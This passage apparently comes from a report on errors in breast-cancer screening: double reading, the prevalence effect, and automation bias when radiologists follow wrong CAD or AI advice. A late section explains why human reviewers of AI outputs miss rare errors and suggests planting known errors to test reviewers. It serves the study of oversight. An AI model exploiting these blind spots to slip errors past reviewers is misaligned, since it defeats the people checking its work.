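Arbitration can discard part of what a second reader adds. Klompenhouwer's group later asked a third reader to settle the disagreements from their study. For the blinded readings, this would have lowered the recall rate from 3.3% to 2.2% and the catch rate from 83% to 76%, about the same as unblinded reading without arbitration.

The English figures support the same conclusion. In Quinn and colleagues' tables, at least one reader flagged 3,931 of the women who had cancer, counting first and later screens together, but the programme found only 3,539 cancers at the screen itself. So at least 392 of the flagged women, or about 10%, were diagnosed only later. Not all of these were failures of arbitration, because some readers will have flagged a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast, and some women were recalled but had further tests that found nothing.

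The clearest case comes from a Dutch study, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening and effect of type and number*. Two radiographers, who take the images and are not physicians, read each of 106,093 examinations before two radiologists did. The radiographers flagged 713 examinations that both radiologists had passed. Two radiologists then reviewed these alongside the radiographers' findings and referred 122 of the women, 36 of whom had cancer. Of the 591 women they did not refer, 28 were later found to have cancer where the radiographers had flagged something.

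Radiologists rejected 28 of the 64 cancers that only the radiographers had noticed, even after someone had pointed them out, so a failure to look does not explain these rejections. Rejecting them may still have been reasonable, since the programme would have had to refer 591 more women to find those 28 cancers. But a reviewer who can see errors that others miss is of limited use if the people who make the final decision can't recognise those errors.

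### Reading the batch backwards

Two readers may also miss the same case because both are tired when they reach it. Readers in England work through batches of images, usually in the same order, so any lapse in attention late in the batch would affect both readings of the same women's images. If one reader started from the end, every woman would have at least one reader who was fairly fresh.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this in a randomised trial called CO-OPS, with 1,194,147 women at 46 English centres. For each batch, a computer assigned the two readers to read the cases in the same order or in opposite orders. The median batch had 35 cases.

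| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer found | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Reversing the order also made no difference to cancer detection or recall at the centres with blinded second readers, so copying does not explain the result.

The more likely reason is that there was no late lapse to correct, because first readers found cancer at about the same rate throughout a batch. The share of women they wanted to recall did fall, from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the fortieth position.

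The trial could not count missed cancers because they had not yet come to light. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) added three years of interval cancers to the data. The catch rate still did not fall, even after 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, while the readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms. They may have become stricter about what to recall, and mainly dropped recalls that would have found nothing. The readers chose their own pace and breaks, so the result may not hold for people on a fixed schedule. Still, it suggests that changing the order of the work will do little to reduce the misses two readers share.

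(CO-OPS also supplied the data for Cooper, for Quinn and for the cohort of 805,206 women. Their results therefore describe largely the same readers in the same two years, and their agreement with one another counts for less than it would if they came from separate programmes.)

### The cancers that only the second reader finds

These cancers tend to look less dangerous. In the English cohort, 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader found were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which has not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the others. The invasive ones were smaller (14.2 millimetres on average, compared with 16.7), had spread to fewer lymph nodes and tended to be lower grade. Grade describes how abnormal the cells look under a microscope, and low-grade cancers usually grow slowly. Coolen and colleagues found that 59% of the invasive cancers the second reader added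 were the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found.

Researchers disagree about whether finding the cancers that a second reader catches helps the women who have them. Small cancers are easier to treat, and screening is meant to find them early. But some would never have caused symptoms, so a woman who has one gains nothing from surgery. Detecting such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the second reader's finds may be overdiagnosed.

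Some of the additional cancers are more serious. In the Dutch study, high-grade cancers made up a similar share of the invasive cancers found by each reader (15% for the second reader and 12% for the first). Edwards, Jenkins and Stevens (2016), in *Is double reading still a requirement in the NHSBSP*, examined 450 cancers in Wales that only one of two readers had flagged. Of the 317 invasive cancers, about two-thirds were of intermediate grade (172) or high grade (39). They didn't compare these with cancers that both readers flagged, but their audit shows that cancers flagged by only one reader are not all trivial. None of these studies followed the women for long enough to see whether the second reading saved lives.

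Cancers that both readers miss can be much more serious than those found at screening. Houssami and Hunter report that, in an older group of Welsh women, ten-year survival was 82% for those whose cancer was found at screening and 55% for those with an interval cancer that reviewers judged to have been missed. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the tumours themselves, because a missed cancer has had more time to grow before treatment. Still, a second reader's value depends on which errors they catch as well as how many.

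### Why two readers miss the same cancers

Much of the overlap needs no explanation beyond the images. Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, modelled readers in Sweden, England and Norway. Each reader j has a general readiness to flag cancers, r_j, and each cancer k has a value C_k for how easy it is to recognise. The reader flags the cancer with probability

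e^(r_j + C_k) / (1 + e^(r_j + C_k)).

Suppose two readers both have an r of 1, and half of the cancers are easy (C = 2) and half are hard (C = −2). Each reader catches 95% of the easy cancers and 27% of the hard ones, or 61% overall. But nearly all of the cancers the first reader misses are hard, so the second reader catches only 31% of the cancers the first missed. Neither reader influences the other's decisions, but they miss many of the same cancers because those cancers are hard for both.

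Shared training probably adds to this. Readers learn where cancers usually appear and what they look like from similar teaching cases, so they may skip the same places and dismiss the same shadows. *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets*, a feasibility study, describes a model that uses image features to pick out mammograms that most readers in a group are likely to get wrong. Such shared weaknesses would lead the whole group, not just one person, to repeat the same misses. Readers may also share a source of information. In the study by Coolen and colleagues, the two radiologists could not see each other's readings, but both could see whether the mammographer would have recalled the woman.

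In simulations with their model, Gommers and colleagues found that pairing readers whose statistics differ, such as one with a high catch rate and one with a low catch rate, did no better than pairing readers at random. The only approach that helped was pairing readers with similar false alarm rates, which slightly reduced false alarms and left the catch rate about the same. However, the model gives each cancer a single level of difficulty for all readers, so it cannot represent the sort of difference that would matter most, such as one reader being good at spotting tiny calcium deposits and the other at spotting distorted tissue.

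There is little evidence on second readers with different strengths. In the study by Duijm and colleagues, a single radiologist caught 63.9% of cancers, which implies about 278 misses. A second radiologist, who could see the first decision, caught 37 of them, or 13%. The pair of radiographers would have caught 87, or 31%, if the programme had referred every woman they flagged. Their different training may have helped, but there were also two of them, and they read the images before any radiologist had given an opinion. Referring every woman they flagged would also have added about 760 referrals, compared with 133 for the second radiologist. Individual skill mattered as well, since two of the study's eight radiologists, both breast specialists, made 25 of the 37 extra catches.

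Another proposal is to pair readers whose eyes follow complementary paths across an image. *Radiomic analysis of cohort-specific diagnostic errors in reading dense mammograms* explains that this is difficult in practice because programmes rarely have records of their readers' eye movements and because search habits change as readers gain skill. Giving the second reader a different task may be easier. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a second radiologist told to look for lung nodules would probably have missed the breast tumour about as often as the first, but one working from the list of possible diseases would very probably have found it.

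A second reader with different weaknesses can catch more of what the first reader missed than one who catches more errors overall. Suppose the first reader catches 70 of 100 errors. A second reader who also catches 70, but only a third of the 30 the first reader missed, brings the total to 80. One who catches only 50, but half of those 30, brings it to 85. A programme that chose between them by overall catch rate would pick the one who adds less.

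## Why rare abnormalities are missed more often

However a screening programme pairs its readers, almost none of the images they read show cancer. This matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a finding known as the prevalence effect.

### Tools, luggage and a screening game

Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005 with untrained people, who looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that they missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1% did. The searchers had unlimited time to look at each picture, so targets did not disappear before they could be noticed, as they can in older experiments on vigilance. False alarms fell as misses rose. When Wolfe and a colleague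 later made targets very common, people missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms.

How rare each kind of target is seems to matter, as well as how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes research by Stephen Mitroff and a colleague on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Mitroff points out that any one sign of breast cancer can be ten times rarer than the cancer itself.

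### Old cancers in a clinic's daily work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect among radiologists at work. They collected mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without. Some of the cancers were found at screening. Others were on images that a reader had passed as normal a year or two before the diagnosis, but on which the study's radiologist could see the tumour in hindsight. The women without cancer had stayed free of it for at least two years.

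Over nine months, the researchers slipped the 100 cases, under invented names, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. Each case went to only one radiologist. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported that an inserted case seemed out of place. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

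| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The comparison left out any case that one of the six radiologists had already read in the clinic, so memories of particular cases cannot explain the result.

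Of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic, all six later readers found the same seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so all 15 were detectable. This does not by itself show that rarity caused the misses, because a second radiologist catches many of the first one's misses even when both work at the same low prevalence. The evidence for a prevalence effect is the gap between the 30% and 12% miss rates.

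The clinic and the test session differed in more than prevalence, which weakens the design. In the session, the radiologists knew they were being tested, and a false alarm could not send a healthy woman for a biopsy. Either difference could have made them more willing to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They also explain that a cleaner experiment is impractical because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal cases.

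*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared radiologists' readings of the same mammograms in the clinic and in a laboratory, and found that they performed better in the clinic. This counts somewhat against the idea that radiologists read better in a laboratory. But the two laboratory sessions may have differed in ways that matter, so we can't tell from this finding how much of the 18-point gap is due to prevalence.

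Wolfe has suggested that low prevalence may cause perhaps half of the misses in breast screening. Readers in the study missed 30% of cancers when cancers were rare, which is in the range that screening programmes report, and 12% when they were common. If he is right, low prevalence is one of the largest known causes of missed cancers. However, the estimate assumes that prevalence explains the whole gap and that the fairly subtle cancers in the study were typical.

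### A stricter criterion

One explanation of the prevalence effect is that people demand more evidence before reporting something rare. This can be sensible, because an apparent sighting of something rare is more likely to be a mistake. A simple model shows how much more evidence they should demand.

Let x be the amount of evidence for an abnormality that the reader gets from an image. Among normal images, x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among abnormal images, the curve has the same shape but a mean of d′ ("d-prime"), so a larger d′ makes the two kinds of image easier to tell apart. If f₀(x) and f₁(x) are the heights at x of the curves for normal and abnormal images, the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) measures how strongly the evidence favours an abnormality.

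If a share p of all images is abnormal, an image with evidence x is more likely to be abnormal than normal when p f₁(x) > (1 − p) f₀(x). A reader who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad should therefore report an abnormality when

f₁(x)/f₀(x) > (1 − p)/p.

The threshold is 1 when half of the images are abnormal and 99 when 1% are. For these two curves, the likelihood ratio equals e^(d′x − d′²/2), so the rule is to report an abnormality when

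x > d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′.

With d′ = 2 and p = 0.5, the cut-off is 1, which is one standard deviation below the average abnormal image, so the ideal reader misses 16% of abnormalities. With p = 0.01, the cut-off rises to 3.3, well above the average abnormal image, and the ideal reader misses about 90%.

Few people would accept that result for cancer, because a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary recall. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold becomes (1 − p)/(kp). At a prevalence of 1%, a k of 99 brings it back to 1:

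| Prevalence | Harm of a miss relative to a false alarm (k) | Likelihood ratio required | Abnormalities missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 16% | 16% |

Catching the extra cancers means raising many more false alarms. Of 10,000 images at a prevalence of 1%, 100 are abnormal. If misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the ideal reader misses 90 of the abnormal images and raises about five false alarms. If a miss is weighted 99 times as heavily as a false alarm (k = 99), the same reader misses 16 and raises about 1,570 false alarms.

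People adjust their threshold in the direction the ideal-reader model predicts, but by much less. Fitting the same two curves to the radiologists' results gives a required likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in the clinic and 0.6 in the test session. Their threshold was therefore about twice as high in the clinic, whereas an ideal reader with constant weights would have set it 99 times as high.

The fit also suggests that the stricter criterion explains only part of the gap. If the radiologists had kept the d′ of the test session (about 1.8) and only become strict enough to lower their false alarms from 27% to 20%, they would have missed 17% of the cancers instead of 30%. The rest of the gap would have to come from a lower d′ in the clinic, about 1.4. This calculation is uncertain because the clinic's false alarm rate rests on ten false alarms among 50 normal cases. That count is just compatible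 with a true rate of 10%, in which case the stricter criterion could explain the whole gap.

### An earlier end to the search

People may also miss rare targets because, after many images with nothing to find, they stop looking sooner. Kunar describes a model by Wolfe and Van Wert in which people need more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, and also give up searching sooner. As evidence that people give up sooner, Rich and colleagues recorded fewer eye movements when targets were rare, and more misses in which the searcher never looked at the target.

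Radiologists also spend less time on images they expect to be normal. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 radiologists look for lung nodules in 30 chest films, half of them abnormal. The researchers kept the films the same but varied how many they told the radiologists were abnormal. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* compiles the viewing times from this experiment and a similar one. Radiologists spent eight to ten seconds on a normal film when they expected nine films in 30 to be abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22 to be abnormal.

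The two mechanisms need different remedies. A reader who has become too strict about what to report could catch more abnormalities by reporting weaker suspicions, but that would not help them find an abnormality in a part of the image they never reached.

Researchers have proposed three further causes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses are slips of the hand. People who almost always press the "absent" key get into a rhythm and press it before they can stop themselves, and they often correct the answer if given the chance. Kunar cites several later experiments in which people still missed rare targets more often after researchers removed such slips, so this can be only part of the explanation. Slips probably matter less in radiology, where a reader has to complete a report.

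The second possible cause is boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After one in four displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and the 10% group reported wandering more often in displays with a T. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions of who would miss a target.

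Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering is the whole cause, and their response times support this caution. Mind wandering made people slower to answer that a display had no T, but low prevalence made them faster. Something other than mind wandering must therefore make people stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

Finally, rarity may change how an image looks to an expert. Trueblood (2019) reports a study of blood-cell images in which prevalence changed people's criterion but not their ability to tell the cells apart. In a model of the decision process, novices' bias seemed to come from leaning towards one answer from the start, and experts' bias from taking in the image itself differently. If so, advice to report more readily might help novices more than experts.

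### Results that seem to disagree

Some studies of radiologists found no prevalence effect, but several of them used a measure that a stricter criterion would not change. David Gur's group tested 14 readers at five levels of prevalence and detected no difference in the area under the ROC curve. Misses could still have risen, because a change of criterion only moves the reader along the curve. In the ideal reader's table, the area is 0.92 in every row, although the miss rate ranges from 16 to 90%.

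If readers stop before they have seen the whole image, however, the area should shrink, because they have less information for telling abnormal images from normal ones. Gur's result is therefore evidence against a large effect of stopping early, at least in the laboratory. Reed and colleagues added to this evidence by finding that radiologists who expected more abnormalities looked for longer but were no more accurate by the same measure. But the lowest prevalence that Reed's radiologists expected was 30%, about a hundred times the prevalence in breast screening.

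*The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007) reports a reanalysis of the group's own data, in which readers' average confidence that an abnormality was present rose as abnormalities became rarer, by about the same amount for normal and abnormal cases. Evans and colleagues cite this reanalysis as consistent with a shift in criterion. It is, but the shift is in the wrong direction to explain more misses, because readers who become more confident that a rare abnormality is present should miss fewer of them.

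Feedback may help to explain such reversals. In an earlier experiment with simple categories, low prevalence had also had the opposite of its usual effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) followed up that experiment and found that the effect of prevalence depended on feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both experts and novices adjusted their criterion to the prevalence only when they received feedback on their answers. The clinical result does not fit this neatly, because radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic even though those who pass a cancer as normal seldom find out soon.

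Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, measured misses and found that experts did not miss rare lesions more often than common ones. Ten radiologists and ten novices looked at 2,000 slices of lung scans for up to one second each and had to name any lesion. Forty per cent of the slices contained a bulla (an air pocket, usually harmless), 8% a hazy nodule that can be an early cancer, and 2% a cancer.

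| Lesion | Share of slices | Missed by radiologists | Missed by novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla | 40% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Hazy nodule | 8% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

The radiologists missed the rare cancers less often than the common bullae. Nakashima and colleagues think the radiologists tried harder to find the serious lesions, which amounts to giving cancer a high k. They also suggest that having to name the lesion kept people from habitually answering "absent". The novices' miss rate rose as the lesions became rarer, but the estimates were too imprecise for the rise to be statistically significant.

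This result conflicts with the idea that rare kinds of target are always missed more often, but it hardly conflicts with the breast clinic result. Half of the slices contained a lesion, so the radiologists never went through a long run of normal images. The researchers also chose lesions that were easy enough for novices to recognise. A cancer appeared as a white circle larger than the surrounding blood vessels, so a stricter criterion for reporting one could have had little effect.

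Most other studies of professionals agree with the clinical experiment. Kunar cites lower detection at low prevalence for blood clots in the lung and for wrist fractures, and Wolfe cites similar results for specialists reading cervical smears and for newly trained airport screeners. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists reported too many abnormalities on chest films when the patients' histories led them to expect more. There is good evidence that expectations change how readily radiologists report abnormalities, but weaker evidence on how many cancers they miss as a result.

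### Attempts to reduce the effect

The effect has been hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven methods that Wolfe's group tried in 2007, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one raised the catch rate on rare targets. It interrupted the work with bursts of practice in which targets were common and people were told after each answer whether they were right. The bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they made people more willing to report a target.

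*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews other attempts to reduce the effect. Filming people as they searched made them more accurate in general, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Showing each display in two halves did not help either. The effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that looked most like the target, even if they thought no target was there. However, this produces a suspect in every normal image, so someone still has to decide which suspects are real. When other researchers added that decision as a second step, the prevalence effect came back.

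Becker and colleagues then tested practice bursts on students looking for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Some students had a burst of 50 practice displays halfway through, half with a T. For others, 50 practice displays that each contained a T were scattered through the task. Both groups got feedback on the practice displays only, and both caught more of the real targets than without practice. False alarms did not increase, but they were so rare (below 2.2%) that a change in criterion might not have shown up.

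In a second experiment, students searched for two targets, a T and an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the practice displays. The more often a target appeared in practice, the more the students' catch rate for it improved. Their catch rate did not improve for a target that never appeared in practice.

In an eye-tracking version of the experiment, one letter made up 80% of the practice targets, and students looked first at items resembling that letter. They did not examine more items overall before answering that no target was there. With practice, they failed to look at the target in 12.5% of the displays that contained one, down from 17.8%. Practice seems to have helped by directing their search towards particular shapes rather than by making it more thorough. In another experiment, practice displays helped even without feedback, though mainly for the letter that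 appeared most often.

It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to professional work. Many countries already insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays of bags that airport screeners check, and tell the screener afterwards. Becker and colleagues cite a report that detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, but the performance data are classified. As of 2016, Wolfe had not had a chance to try practice bursts in radiology. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did no better than having two people screen the images. This is a demanding comparison because a second reader also catches random misses.

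A second person may reduce the effect, but the experimental results are mixed. Working in pairs did not reduce it in the experiment by Wolfe's group, while Kunar found that pairs missed fewer targets when searching mammograms. Two people in the same room became better at telling abnormal images from normal ones, whereas two people in separate rooms were less strict as a pair. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding people for finding rare targets reduced the effect. This fits the ideal reader's table, because anyone who misses a target loses the reward.

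### Reviewing a system that seldom errs

The better an AI system becomes, the more its reviewers' work resembles screening. If they were affected as much as the untrained people in Wolfe's first experiment, the numbers for 1,000 outputs would look like this:

| Share of outputs with an error | Errors present | Miss rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
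| 10% | 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

A better system still reduces the number of missed errors, even though reviewers miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. Even a reviewer who missed all ten errors in the last row would let through fewer than the 16 missed in the row above. But while errors become 50 times rarer, missed errors become only 12 times rarer. Anyone who assumed that reviewers still caught 93% of errors would expect fewer than one missed error instead of three. This difference matters most where a single error could do great harm.

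A high overall error rate may also hide how rare the serious errors are. Suppose one in ten of an AI system's code changes contains a clumsy variable name and one in 2,000 opens a security hole. A reviewer finds errors all the time and has no sense of searching for something rare, but may be poor at spotting security holes. If code reviewers behave as the students' eye movements suggest, the reviewer could even learn from the frequent naming errors to look at names first. The reviewer could check for security holes in a separate pass, but would almost never find any.

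A reviewer's criterion for flagging a change depends on incentives as well as habit. If a company's engineers complain whenever a reviewer delays a sound change, but nobody traces a failure back to the person who approved it, the reviewer will learn to treat false alarms as the worse mistake. When only 1% of changes contain errors, even an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 who weighted misses and false alarms equally would approve nine in ten of the errors. Managers who want rare errors caught therefore have to accept many needless objections and tell reviewers so in advance.

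Tests in which errors are common probably overstate the share of errors people catch in ordinary work. About half of the outputs in Wen and colleagues' question task were wrong, so the evaluators had good reason to be suspicious. They caught 35% of the wrong answers after RLHF, and reviewers who saw only one wrong answer in 100 might catch a smaller share. The same may happen during training, since raters who see fewer errors as a model improves could become less likely to mark down the ones that remain.

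Rarity and selection are therefore easy to confuse. If reviewers catch 80% of an early model's errors and 40% of a later one's, the later errors may be harder for people to see, or they may just be rarer. Planting the same known errors among both models' outputs, at a rate too low to change what reviewers expect, would help separate the two explanations. If reviewers also caught fewer of the planted errors in the later model's outputs, rarity or fatigue would be the more likely cause. If they caught just as many, the later model's own errors would probably be harder to catch.

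## Reading images with an AI's advice

People may miss rare abnormalities because they stop looking too soon or demand too much evidence. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software might help with both problems by marking areas of a mammogram that could contain a cancer. A reader then decides whether each mark means anything. Newer AI systems may also score the whole image or suggest a diagnosis. Kunar cites an estimate that CAD cost more than $400 million a year, although studies in clinics had found little benefit. One possible reason for the limited benefit is that readers also follow the software when it is wrong.

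### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a joint statement by European and North American societies, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. Errors of commission, which mainly cause false alarms, occur when a person accepts a false alert, for instance by recalling a woman because the software marked a harmless spot. Errors of omission, which mainly cause misses, occur when a person fails to notice that the machine has failed, for instance by passing a mammogram quickly because it has no marks.

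People can also reject a machine's advice when they should accept it, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* calls algorithmic aversion.

Errors of omission are harder to guard against, because without an alert the reader has nothing specific to evaluate. *MDEF-AI* argues that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, and do so more as they come to trust the system. This is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a program marks something on 90% of images with cancer and 75% of images without it. A mark multiplies the odds of cancer by only 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. The absence of any mark is much stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. If a better program marked 99% of images with cancer and still 75% of the others, an unmarked image would have only 0.04 times the original odds. Readers would then have good reason to worry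 less about unmarked images, and would be less likely to catch the few cancers among them.

### Cancers without a mark

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, came across this effect while studying something else. A British trial with 50 readers had found that CAD did not significantly change their average catch rate or false alarm rate, but its 180 cases included only about 16 cancers that the program had not marked correctly. To study how readers respond to such failures, Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed. Twenty readers from the trial read these cases with the program's marks and recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers then gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks, to find out whether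 the cases were simply difficult.

| What the program did | Cancers | Recalled by readers with the marks | Recalled by readers without the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The first row is a reason for caution about the last row, which looks like strong evidence for errors of omission. Readers with marks also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, though a correct mark can hardly make a cancer harder to find. That difference could be due to chance, or the readers without marks may have been more willing to recall women in general, which would fit their slightly higher false alarm rate (14% against 10%). Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first.

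Comparing odds gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The odds that a reader with marks recalled a cancer were 0.47 times those of a reader without them when the mark was correct, 0.58 times when it was in the wrong place and 0.31 times when there was no mark. Only for the unmarked cancers was the gap larger than a general difference between the groups could explain. Some of these cancers were probably invisible to anyone. After the researchers removed six that experienced readers thought undetectable, readers with marks recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without them recalled 54%.

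Alberdi and colleagues suggest that missing marks could mislead readers in two ways. Readers may search an unmarked image less thoroughly, or they may notice something ambiguous and dismiss it because the program has not marked it. In the second case, software meant to prevent perceptual misses would cause cognitive ones.

The readers also had little warning that the program had become less reliable. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had contained one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked normal cases. The new set contained nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked normal cases. Only ten of the 20 readers completed a questionnaire afterwards, but five of those ten thought the marks had been more useful than before, because fewer were distracting.

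### Deliberately wrong advice

A later experiment in Rhode Island avoided the problem of comparing different groups by having the same radiologists read 90 chest films in four sessions at least a month apart. Each time, they said whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three sessions, the radiologists received advice that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an AI program. The advice was wrong for 12 films, labeling four films with cancer as normal and eight normal films as abnormal.

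The researchers also varied how they presented the advice. They told the radiologists either that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file or that it would be deleted. In one session, a box outlined the suspicious area on each film with an abnormal AI result.

| Session | Misses on the four cancers called normal | False alarms on the eight normal films called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.7% | 51.4% |
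| Advice kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Advice deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Advice kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

All three kinds of advice led to more misses. The four cancers were easy to spot, as the 2.7% shows, so wrong advice can make radiologists fail to report something they would normally report. Correct advice made them more accurate.

The effects of how the advice is presented are less certain. Radiologists raised significantly more false alarms when the advice stayed on file than when it was deleted, perhaps because they did not want a record of having disagreed with the AI. The difference in misses could be due to chance.

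Boxes significantly reduced misses, even though the four cancers had no boxes. The researchers suggest that boxes on other films saved effort, leaving the radiologists more attention for films without them. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement. The results come from only five radiologists, because the researchers excluded a sixth who doubted the cover story. Five people reading four films give 20 readings per session, so the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% is only two or three readings.

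In a larger experiment, boxes drawn around abnormalities did not protect physicians from wrong advice. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes how 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with help from a simulated AI, which explained its advice either by boxing the abnormality or by showing similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with similar images, not a clear difference. They also came to trust the advice faster with boxes, whether it was right or wrong.

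Experience helps radiologists catch an AI's errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms were. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
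|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion at all.

### Advice from a working system

Real software has also lowered radiologists' catch rate. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested a commercial AI system on mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom had a cancer diagnosed within two years. Two radiologists read each examination and discussed the ones that either had flagged. They did this first without the AI, then with it at least six weeks later. With the AI, their catch rate fell from 81% to 75%, and their false alarm rate fell from 33% to 14%. They found 16 cancers they had missed the first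 time, but missed 39 they had found.

Much of this apparent harm was a change of criterion. In the two-curve model used earlier for prevalence, d′ rises from about 1.3 without the AI to about 1.75 with it, so the radiologists became better at telling the two kinds of image apart while also becoming stricter. The AI was strict too. It used a threshold set to match radiologists in ordinary screening instead of its makers' threshold, and on its own it flagged 69% of the cancers and 4% of the normal examinations.

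The AI's influence was almost entirely reassuring. After seeing its output, the radiologists withdrew a flag 168 times and added one only six times. They withdrew flags more often for subtle signs, such as distorted tissue, than for calcium deposits. Of the withdrawals, 111 were right and 57 were wrong. In ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, a far larger share would have been right, and a radiologist would have had even less reason to notice the wrong ones.

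### Prompts when cancer is rare

Half of the women in that study had cancer, so it cannot show how prompts work when cancer is rare. Psychologists have studied this with students. Kunar cites work by Drew and colleagues in which people searched for a T among Ls, and a wrong prompt did more harm when targets were rare than when they were common.

In her own experiments, Kunar taught students to recognise cancers and showed them sets of 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which showed a cancer. A red box marked the cancer on 60 of those 100 and the wrong place on 20, while the other 20 had no box. Boxes also appeared on 225 of the 900 normal images. Students missed few of the correctly marked cancers but many of the others, especially those without a box.

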